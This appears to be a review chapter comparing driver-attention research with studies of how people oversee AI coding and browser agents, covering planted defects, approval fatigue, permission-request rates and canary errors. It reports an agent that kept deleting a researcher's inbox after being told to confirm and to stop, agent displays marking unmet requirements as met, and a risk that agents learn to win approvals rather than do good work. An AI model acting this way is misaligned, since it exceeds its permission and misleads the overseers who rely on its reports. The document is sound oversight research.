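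People are often poor judges of their own attention. Several Tesla users said that automation made them more attentive, because they could look further ahead or check their mirrors more often. This may be true, but a driver who is daydreaming usually doesn't notice, and remembers the lapse only if something interrupts it. The Australian driver discovered a lapse on arriving at a red light with no memory of braking. Interviews therefore tend to miss lapses that ended without incident, which are probably most of them.

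Drivers may also want to make a good impression, which gives them an obvious reason to exaggerate when they claim to be alert at all times. They have little reason to invent an admission, such as telling a researcher on video that they jiggle the wheel to silence a reminder, so admissions deserve more weight than assurances.

The researchers recruited the Tesla sample through online Tesla groups, where enthusiasts may trust the car more than other owners do. But Tesla had chosen FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores, so they may also have been more careful. Both interview studies provide better evidence that a motive exists than of how common it is. Only one person did the overall coding of the Australian interviews, and Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their own judgement shaped the Tesla results.

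Suryana and colleagues recommend combining interviews with data from the car. Researchers could, for example, ask a driver at the end of a trip why they had nudged the wheel, then compare the answer with the video. Asking so soon would give the driver less time to forget or to invent a better explanation. But drivers who expect to be asked about every nudge may behave differently, so the researchers would again be studying people who know they are being watched.

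## Experiments on overseeing software agents

Someone who asks a software agent to write a program is in a similar position to the driver of a Level 2 car. The agent does the work, the person is responsible for the result, and the agent may give no sign that it has made a mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 12 programmers oversee billing code in which an agent had ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The code passed the task's automatic checks, and three of the programmers handed it over with the error still in it.

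An error like this, which causes no visible failure or warning, is a **silent defect**. Supervising an agent largely means finding such errors, so a control measure is useful here only if its scores differ between people who find them and people who don't.

### The driving measures, one by one

| Driving measure | Nearest equivalent for a reviewer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Take-over time | Time from an alert, or from the error, to the first correction | A silent defect gives no alert and may surface weeks later |
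| Gaze | Which lines the reviewer looks at, and for how long | The error may be something the agent left out |
| Hands on the wheel | Clicks, messages to the agent, test runs | People can do all of these by routine |
| Secondary-task response | Speed of answering a vibration while reading code | A slow answer doesn't show what the person was attending to |
| Quality of the manoeuvre | Whether the correction removes the error | Someone has to know what the error was |
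| Self-report | Ratings of confidence or thoroughness | People can be confident in faulty work |

Measuring take-over time requires a starting point. In driving studies, researchers can at least use looming, the growth of an approaching object's image. Code review has no equivalent cue, because a faulty line looks the same a minute or a month after the agent wrote it. Researchers could start the clock when the agent writes the line, when the reviewer opens the file or when a customer complains, and they would get very different times. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a study of one agent system in daily operation, reports that people had taken between 13 hours and 60 days to detect past failures. These delays are too long to measure in a laboratory session.

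Speed also matters less than in driving, where braking ten seconds late may mean a crash. A programmer who finds an error after ten minutes has done little harm if nobody is using the program yet.

Take-over time makes more sense as a measure when an agent's actions take effect at once. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and did not stop when told to. Reaction time is worth measuring in such a case, but the researcher did react and the agent didn't respond, which is a failure of tracking that no measure of the person would have revealed.

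Keyboard activity is the closest equivalent in software work to a driver's hands on the wheel. In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 55 students spent up to an hour on a programming exercise with a tool that suggested one line at a time. Without telling the students, the researchers made the tool sometimes suggest an unsuitable line, such as one that counted down where the program needed to count up. Students who accepted more suggestions by pressing the Tab key also accepted more of the unsuitable ones, with a correlation of 0.73. Some of this correlation is built into the measure, because a student who accepts every suggestion will accept all the unsuitable ones. But it would have been weaker if the students had been good at distinguishing unsuitable lines from suitable ones.

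Students who waited longer before responding to a suggestion accepted slightly fewer planted errors (a correlation of −0.26). Neither waiting time nor use of the Tab key was closely related to how well their finished programs worked.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) applied a driving measure to programming almost unchanged. It used the Detection Response Task, the vibration test from the Utah commuter study. Twenty computer science students read short pieces of code with or without an AI chatbot and then answered questions about the code. With the chatbot, they took 11.2% longer to respond to the vibration, although they didn't rate the work as harder. They understood the code about equally well, scoring 3.22 out of 4 with the chatbot and 3.23 without it.

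White and colleagues conclude that AI assistance adds mental effort that people don't notice. A slow response is as ambiguous here as it is in a car. It could come from a student checking every line or from one of the roughly one in four who described letting the chatbot's explanations replace reading the code. Typing also interferes with pressing the response button, much as reaching for the steering wheel may have done in Utah. The researchers removed responses made while students were typing, and without this step the slowdown would have been 13.5%. The experiment didn't test whether students with slower responses found more errors.

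A measure can also stop working when the task changes. Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, recorded brain activity, eye movements, skin conductance and heart rate at two universities. Skin conductance correlated significantly with performance when people programmed alone, but not when they had an AI assistant. This is consistent with skin conductance being a valid cue, in Brunswik's sense, only for the first task. However, the difference in significance doesn't establish that the two correlations differ.

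The quality of the correction is the measure closest to what control requires. Researchers can score it because they planted the error and know the answer. An employer usually can't, since nobody knows how many errors remain in a program that seems to work. Unlike a near-miss on the road, which a car's sensors can record, a software defect that nobody notices leaves no record.

### What carries over from driving

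Software experiments don't have to reproduce motion, the problem on which simulator designers have spent the most effort. Participants can use the same screen, keyboard and programs as at work, so physical fidelity can be close to perfect. Hutchison and colleagues, for example, built their tool into a widely used code editor. But the stakes, the failure rate and the participants' state can still differ from those at work, so an experiment that looks exactly like office work can be as unrepresentative as an hour in a simulator.

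Some findings about drivers probably apply here as well. If good agents seldom fail, reviewers will seldom see an error, and people who search for rare targets become reluctant to report one. An agent's success also builds trust. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking the system's work at first, then deciding "I can offload this" once it was doing well. A Tesla user had given a similar reason for relaxing with Autopilot.

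In both settings, a person can be active without being attentive. Another interviewee said that even a long exchange with an agent can be mindless if it consists mostly of "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". Such replies may be as weak a sign of attention as a nudge of the steering wheel, but a count of messages would make the person look closely involved in the work.

### Thirty-six programmers and an agent

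In the main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a silent defect and one with a blatant defect. The blatant defect made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment that exposed the problem. The order varied between participants but was the same in both rounds for each participant.

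Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. A program had to pass the checks before they could hand it over, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions. After the first round, they learned how their three programs had done. Two tasks, one of them with a silent defect, had no usable outcome, which left 71 silent-defect tasks.

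The researchers distinguished three kinds of oversight.

| Kind of oversight | What it means | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they checked | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5 |
| Behavioural | What people visibly did to check the work | Reading code, running examples, rereading the requirements, questioning the agent |
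| Effective | Whether the checking worked | Whether they found and fixed the defect |

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher for defects they fixed than for those they missed. Learning their first-round results didn't reliably change this.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing the same person's checking on different tasks. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. Someone who always gives high ratings isn't necessarily more thorough than someone who gives low ones, so an employer couldn't use a fixed score as a pass mark.

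Behavioural oversight was common, with participants doing at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 tasks (92%). An employer who counted any extra check as adequate supervision would have passed all 65. The researchers' counts show where the 43 misses arose.

| What happened | Misses |
|---|---|
| The participant made no check aimed at a particular requirement | 29 |
| They checked a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
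| They produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| They recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In the billing task, entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal it. Most participants who missed a defect never made a check that could have exposed it. The drivers in Victor and colleagues' study had an obstacle plainly in view, whereas a faulty line of code can look normal until the reviewer considers what it would do in a particular case.

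### Gaze, heartbeat and time

Gaze was not a reliable sign of effective oversight. Across all the silent-defect tasks, participants' eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they resolved the defect (147) than when they missed it (167). But among the 16 participants who resolved one defect and missed another, the rate was about seven points per minute higher in the task they resolved. The overall difference may therefore reflect differences between people who tended to find defects and those who didn't, rather than changes in each person's gaze when they found one. A system that used the overall pattern to warn individual reviewers could warn them at the wrong times.

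The heart and breathing measures from the watch did not distinguish successes from misses, or correct code from faulty code. These measures were averaged over whole tasks, so they could have hidden a brief reaction when someone noticed a problem. Participants' physiological arousal fell over the session, probably because they were getting used to the laboratory.

Participants spent longer on the task when they found the defect (10.8 minutes on average) than when they missed it (5.8 minutes). They also spent a larger share of that time not typing (62% versus 43%), which the researchers think may reflect reading and reasoning.

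However, the extra time may be a result of finding the defect. Participants who find it still have to correct it, perhaps by asking the agent for a new version, and then check the program again, while those who find nothing can hand the program over at once. If everyone read for 5.8 minutes and repairs took another five, the successful participants would spend 10.8 minutes on the task despite reading no longer than anyone else.

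The pauses in typing don't settle this. Multiplying the averages suggests that participants went without typing for about 6.7 minutes when they found the defect and 2.5 minutes when they missed it, which accounts for roughly four of the five extra minutes. Participants who found the defect may have spent that time reading carefully beforehand or waiting for the agent to fix it afterwards. The researchers recorded when each action happened, so they could check which by counting only the time before the first sign that a participant had noticed the defect.

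Time is also a poor guide for comparing different tasks. The billing task had the shortest average time, 6.1 minutes, and the highest success rate, 75%. In a task about merging class times, participants spent 8.7 minutes on average, but only 1 of 12 resolved the defect. The agent's code wrongly merged back-to-back classes, which participants could discover by testing two such classes or by spotting the faulty comparison in the code. If an employer required eight minutes of review for every program, reviewers could meet the requirement without considering back-to-back classes.

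### After a visible failure

A failed check is much like a take-over request, since both are signals that something needs the person's attention now. Dissanayake and colleagues examined whether a failed check also made people more careful afterwards. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct program came in between.

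If this result holds up, vigilance after a failure may last for only one successful task, so an agent that usually succeeds would soon undo the effect of its failures. But the 11 tasks came from six people. Even if the tasks were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 29% to 71% for the larger group and under 1% to 41% for the smaller one. The overall totals also imply one more success after a visible failure than these two groups contain. If it belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%. The researchers call the finding suggestive.

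A comparison of all silent defects before a visible failure with all those after one showed no difference (39% against 40%). This comparison is also weak, because "before" meant earlier in the same round, and by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure and received their first results.

Success rates rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants checked about as often as before, but recognised defects more often. One said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. That suspicion is sensible in an experiment where four of the six programs are faulty, but an office worker whose agent has done well for months has less reason for it. As with repeated take-overs in a simulator, the later results may be more representative of people who have learned what the experiment is testing.

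Another participant said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more when the consequences were serious. The experiment could therefore have overstated people's vigilance because defects were common, or understated it because the defects were harmless.

### A clearer display

Programmers might miss fewer errors if the agent's work were easier to follow. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026) ran three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf and lists its steps as it goes.

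In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the correct answer. Participants also found the list of steps long and repetitive.

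The second study compared three shorter summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the explanation and 65% with the list. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of this may reflect differences in task difficulty. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which was a sound reason to trust its plan, but the error was in how the agent carried it out.

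In the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the original display and linked each item to the relevant step. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with each display. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers reported only overall accuracy and averages for different kinds of judgement, but these averages are enough to work out how many errors participants caught.

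| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught (worked out) | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected (worked out) | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Mean time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Mean confidence when catching a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Mean confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

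The new display did not help participants catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Participants caught errors about 40 seconds faster, but they also became more confident when they were wrong. With the new display, they were on average more confident about the errors they missed than about those they caught. Some requirements had a green tick because the agent had recorded them as met, even if they weren't, and the researchers suspect these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

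With the new display, people found the same number of errors in less time because they had less searching to do. A company that measured only speed and confidence would have concluded that the display improved oversight, but as in take-over experiments, responding faster did not mean responding better. In the programming experiment, by contrast, those who found defects took longer. A short review could therefore mean either that the reviewer was careless or that the display reduced searching.

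These differences are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The confidence intervals for accuracy and speed include the possibility of no effect, and the interval for confidence in missed errors only just excludes it. The researchers wrote the highlights and lists by hand, so an automatic version might do worse. Participants could use the browser to redo the agent's work, and many did, which may have reduced any difference between the two displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore call for studies with more ecological validity.

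### Approving and judging an agent's work

Yan used an online simulation closer to everyday computer use, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other 7, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond them.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and asked about the rest. A third group first wrote rules for kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". The first group let 40% of the unnecessary actions through, the second 46% and the third 60%. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved most of the agent's requests. All three groups reported a high level of control. Some of the third group joined later, without random assignment,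 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

The first group spent about 8 seconds on each of 18 prompts. The second group spent longer, about 12 seconds on each of 10 prompts, but approved slightly more of the unnecessary actions.

An approval is also harder to interpret than a missed defect. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Many people may have wanted the call, in which case an agent that made it was responding to their reasons, even though the researchers counted the call as going too far. The approval rate is therefore an uncertain measure of inattention.

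In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge assertions about short functions, a task with a definite answer. An assertion is a statement that a function's result must satisfy. A language model had written the assertions, and half of them were wrong. Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the wrong ones, with about the same confidence. Their signal-detection sensitivity was about 0.6, compared with 3.6 at the end of Mishler and Chen's simulated drive. A car across the centre line is much easier to spot than a logical error, so time on task may matter less here than whether people can see the error at all.

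These rates would probably change if errors became rare. Suppose that only 5% of assertions are wrong and that programmers judge them as they did in the experiment. Out of 1,000 assertions, they would catch about 25 of the 50 wrong ones and reject about 250 good ones. Few people would go on rejecting ten good assertions for every bad one. Programmers would probably become more lenient and then catch even fewer errors.

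Another option is to have the agent make fewer bad decisions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four ways. Plan-based supervision tended to reduce the number of problematic actions agents took, but it did not improve people's ability to correct such actions, once visible, by as much. A low number of incidents may therefore reflect a good plan rather than a person's readiness to step in. Intervention depended partly on whether people recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement. A take-over request alerts a driver to such a moment, but a person supervising an agent often has to recognise it without a prompt.

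### How far these are simulator studies

| Experiment | Length | How common the errors were | What a miss cost the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Six short tasks | Four of six programs, two of them with silent defects | Learned of it after the round |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | One hour | Half the answers | Nothing |
| Yan | About 11 minutes | 7 of 18 actions | Nothing, as no real accounts were involved |
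| Kaufman and colleagues | 45 to 60 minutes | Half the assertions | Nothing |
| Hutchison and colleagues | Up to 60 minutes | Occasional planted suggestions | Possibly a worse program |
| White and colleagues | Six short tasks | None planted | Possibly a lower quiz score |

Like simulator studies, most of these experiments are limited by short sessions, frequent errors and low stakes. Kaufman and colleagues gave each person ten items because attention in a pilot study began to fade after that. This gives cleaner data on whether people can judge assertions, but it excludes the fading attention that might matter most in a working day. De Winter and colleagues had made a similar complaint about time budgets in take-over experiments.

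The low detection rates are still a concern. Participants had just received their instructions and met errors far more often than users of a good agent would, yet in several experiments they missed about half of the errors or more. But they were working on unfamiliar material that they had no reason to care about. A programmer who knows the company's billing system might think of refunds immediately. The exact rates therefore can't be applied to workplaces, even if the gap between confidence and detection can.

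Longer studies would be easier to run with software than with cars. Researchers could put a harmless error into an agent's work and remove it before anyone used the program. They could do this once every few hundred tasks, over months, and compare people who had recently seen a failure with people who hadn't. Reviewers would have to agree to this in advance, and knowing about it might make them more alert, as threat images are meant to do for airport screeners. But a one-hour laboratory study can't detect slow changes such as the one reported in *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), where people who reviewed agents' code became more likely to approve it as they gained experience.

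## How people oversee software agents at work

At work, people often start supervising an agent before it has done anything. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers who used software agents for their jobs at least once a week, and describes four kinds of oversight.

| Kind of oversight | What developers did |
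|---|---|
| Control in advance | Wrote standing instructions, or listed things the agent must never delete |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent, split the job into small pieces, or wrote the crucial lines themselves |
| Monitoring during the work | Glanced at the agent's log, or grew suspicious when it ran unusually long |
| Review afterwards | Read the changes, ran tests, or had another AI model check the result |

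A Level 2 driver has to watch continuously, but these developers rarely did. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the developers gave agents small tasks that they finished quickly. Developers who did notice a problem partway through found it hard to correct. For one developer, taking over usually meant stopping the agent, rewriting the prompt and starting again.

When reviewing finished work, developers took shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others relied on passing tests or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent, and one shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when the two agreed.

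Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can check everything an agent does. The risk depends on the kind of error, since tests often miss silent defects and two agents may agree because they make the same mistake. Developers were also more careful when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. An experiment in which errors have no consequences may therefore resemble work on a prototype more than work on a bank's software.

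Dhanorkar and colleagues complain that controlled research on AI oversight consists of "mostly artificial verification tasks using proxy measures". This is a fair criticism of many experiments with planted errors. Participants usually judge work that an agent has already done, so they can't prevent an error by planning better, and detection rates don't measure their skill at planning. But interviews can't replace such experiments, because developers can't report errors they never noticed. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed also worked for Microsoft, the researchers' employer.

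### Ten steps at a time

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents in a wider range of industries, including banking and healthcare, in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in use or in a pilot. According to their summary, 68% of these agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% rely mainly on human evaluation.

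Both percentages come from small groups because respondents could skip questions. Sixty people answered the question about steps (95% confidence interval about 56% to 79%), and 31 answered the one about evaluation (about 57% to 86%). Respondents could choose several evaluation methods, and 52% chose evaluation by an AI model. The 74% is therefore the share who use human evaluation at all, and the data don't support the word "primarily".

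A ten-step limit gives a person regular chances to intervene, but doesn't ensure that the person will use them well. Some teams restricted the agent so that they depended less on the reviewer's attention. One agent could write bug reports for engineers but couldn't change the running system. Pan and colleagues collected the survey answers between July and October 2025, partly through their own professional networks, and don't present the percentages as lasting estimates. Agents can now work alone for much longer than they could then.

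### What usage records show

The most detailed public records of how people use agents come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions of experience, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

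Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving every action and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start, and they may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. An interruption also doesn't show that the user caught an error. Users were supplying missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Some users interrupted because they already had all the help they needed.

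Letting an agent run longer can also be a sign of competence. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A novice's prompt set off about 5 actions, and an expert's about 12. Yet novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. A company that measured control by how often people stepped in per action would rate the experts below the novices.

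An AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which may have strengthened the measured link between them. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code or whether it contained silent defects.

### Why approval rates are ambiguous

Claude Code traditionally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

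An approval rate depends on three things:

approval rate = 1 − (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of requests that are dangerous, h is the share of dangerous requests that the user refuses, and f is the share of safe requests that the user refuses. Suppose that 1% of requests are dangerous. A user who refuses every dangerous request, plus 2% of the safe ones because they would prefer a different approach, approves about 97% of requests. A user who refuses 3% at random without reading any of them also approves 97%, but lets through 97% of the dangerous ones.

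For the same reason, the rise from 93% to 97% could mean that agents have improved, that users have become less attentive, or that different people now see the requests. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking for approval. Even people who review code carefully may pay little attention to requests. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 coding-agent users in which 61% of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look.

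Users refused 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But a user may refuse a plan because they prefer another design rather than because they noticed a danger.

To tell justified trust from inattention, researchers need requests they know are dangerous. Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks with the agent. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default in place of most requests, blocked 89% of the same commands.

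Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A vigilance decrement could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the results in support of its new default.

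Players of a browser game made 409,000 decisions to approve or deny an agent's commands and missed about a third of the threats, compared with the 86% that Anthropic's testers missed (Wauters, 2026, *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*). About 34% of the game's commands were threats, and research on rare targets would predict fewer misses when threats are that common. But the players, unlike the testers, also knew exactly what to look for, which could explain the gap without any effect of rarity.

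Misreading approvals could also affect the agents, because developers may use approvals as a training signal (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could make agents better at getting approval without improving their work.

### Twice as many changes to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set out to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it.

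| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target, but the number of pull requests grew much faster than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Like a click on a permission request, an approval without comment does not show how carefully the person checked.

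Despite this, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Reverts are a useful outcome measure because the company records them automatically and each one means that somebody judged a change bad enough to remove. But somebody has to notice the problem first, so the measure is least reliable when attention falls, which is also when a company most needs it. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty and people notice and revert half of those, so 2% of changes end in a revert. If the faulty share doubles to 8% while people notice and revert only a quarter, the revert rate is still 2%.

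Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. After adjusting for other factors, He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change, which is mildly reassuring.

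In the study, pull requests labelled as AI-written were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts after the company set its target. A revert undoes an earlier change, so this result doesn't show how often people later undid the AI's work.

He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage. If quality did hold up, the automated reviews may have made up for the missing human ones, or the human reviews may never have caught many faults.

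The company was unusually keen on AI, but reviewers elsewhere also seem to be struggling with volume. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that reviewers on open-source AI projects came to write fewer comments per line on both human-written and AI-written changes. People reviewed AI-written changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Survey results in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that handing reviews to AI doesn't remove the burden.

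### Planting errors in live work

Mitchell and colleagues suggest a more direct measure. An organisation would plant known errors ("canaries") in an agent's output and check whether the person reviewing it catches them, much as airports project false threat images into scans. If the reviewer misses a canary, the organisation could give them a break, a different task or more training.

Planting errors in an agent's output would measure how well reviewers detect them during their own work and under normal time pressure. It could also give a rough estimate of how many real errors they missed. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and find 30 real ones. If real errors are equally easy to find, there were about 50 of them, and about 20 remain. But if the planted errors are obvious typos and the real ones are forgotten requirements, many more than 20 could remain. The best source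 of planted errors is therefore probably a record of the same agent's past mistakes.

The number of planted errors needed to estimate a detection rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is approximately

n = p × (1 − p) × (1.96 / m)²

Comparisons between two periods need more.

| Purpose | Planted errors needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a rate of about 50% to within 10 percentage points | 96 |
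| Estimate the same rate to within 5 points | 384 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% | 95 in each period |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% | 385 in each period |
| Show that a reviewer misses less than 5% | 59, with none missed |

If a reviewer checks 100 changes a month and one of them contains a planted error, collecting 96 results takes eight years. A team of 50 reviewers would need about two months. Planted errors are therefore much better suited to measuring a team, or comparing two ways of displaying an agent's work, than to judging one person. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors has a 67% chance of missing at least one of five, so a single miss is weak grounds for retraining anyone.

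The planted errors would also change what reviewers expect. Suppose one change in 1,000 contains a real error, and reviewers have the sensitivity of 2.56 used earlier for drivers and try to make as few mistakes as possible. They would catch about 8% of errors. Planting an error in one change in 100 would make errors about 11 times as common, and the same reviewers would then catch about 32%. A company that planted errors for two months and then stopped would greatly overestimate how many errors its reviewers normally catch. If it kept planting them, the extra alertness would be a benefit, as long as reviewers didn't learn to recognise the fakes.

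The wasted effort seems modest. If reviewers catch half of 96 planted errors and spend ten minutes on each one they catch, they lose eight hours. Inventing realistic errors would probably take longer.

Planted errors could also end up in the product, which is a more serious problem. If the team of 50 caught half of the planted errors, it would miss about 25 a month. If the company then failed to remove 1% of these in time, about three a year would reach its product. Anthropic's vendor avoided this risk by changing only the text that testers saw, so approving the command ran nothing dangerous. Code is harder to fake because reviewers may run it, so a company would need to plant the error in a separate copy and hold back the real change until the review ended. It would also have to plant the error after any automated review, or the AI reviewer might find it first.

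Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to evaluate staff. Reviewers would then have a reason to hunt for canaries instead of real errors, much as Tesla drivers learned to satisfy the steering-wheel sensor. Reporting results only for whole teams would reduce this problem and lose little, because individual results are too imprecise to be of much use.

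### Which driving findings apply to agents

Researchers have checked some of the findings from driving with people who oversee agents, but often only in part.

| Finding from driving | Evidence from software agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| With experience, people supervise less closely | Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions by hand but interrupt more | Partly checked at work, without measuring attention |
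| People find ways around reminders | Many users write rules that stop permission requests | Checked at work, though some rules are sensible |
| People can look active and still miss the problem | Most programmers who missed silent defects had made extra checks | Checked in the laboratory |
| Detection falls during a session | Paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many requests | Checked once, by comparing different people |
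| People react better after a recent failure | Programmers found more silent defects right after a visible one | Checked in one very small sample |
| People miss more when problems are rare | The browser game and Anthropic's test differ in too many other ways | Analogy |
| Simulator results keep their order or size in real use | No matched comparison in the studies described here | Analogy |

The last row matters most for ecological validity. Eriksson timed the same kind of take-over in a simulator and in a Tesla, but none of these studies gave the same reviewers the same kinds of error in a laboratory session and in their everyday work. A company could make that comparison by testing two displays with planted errors in a one-hour session, then planting similar errors in the same reviewers' normal work for several months. If the display that did better in the session also did better at work,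 the laboratory test would have relative validity for choosing between the displays.
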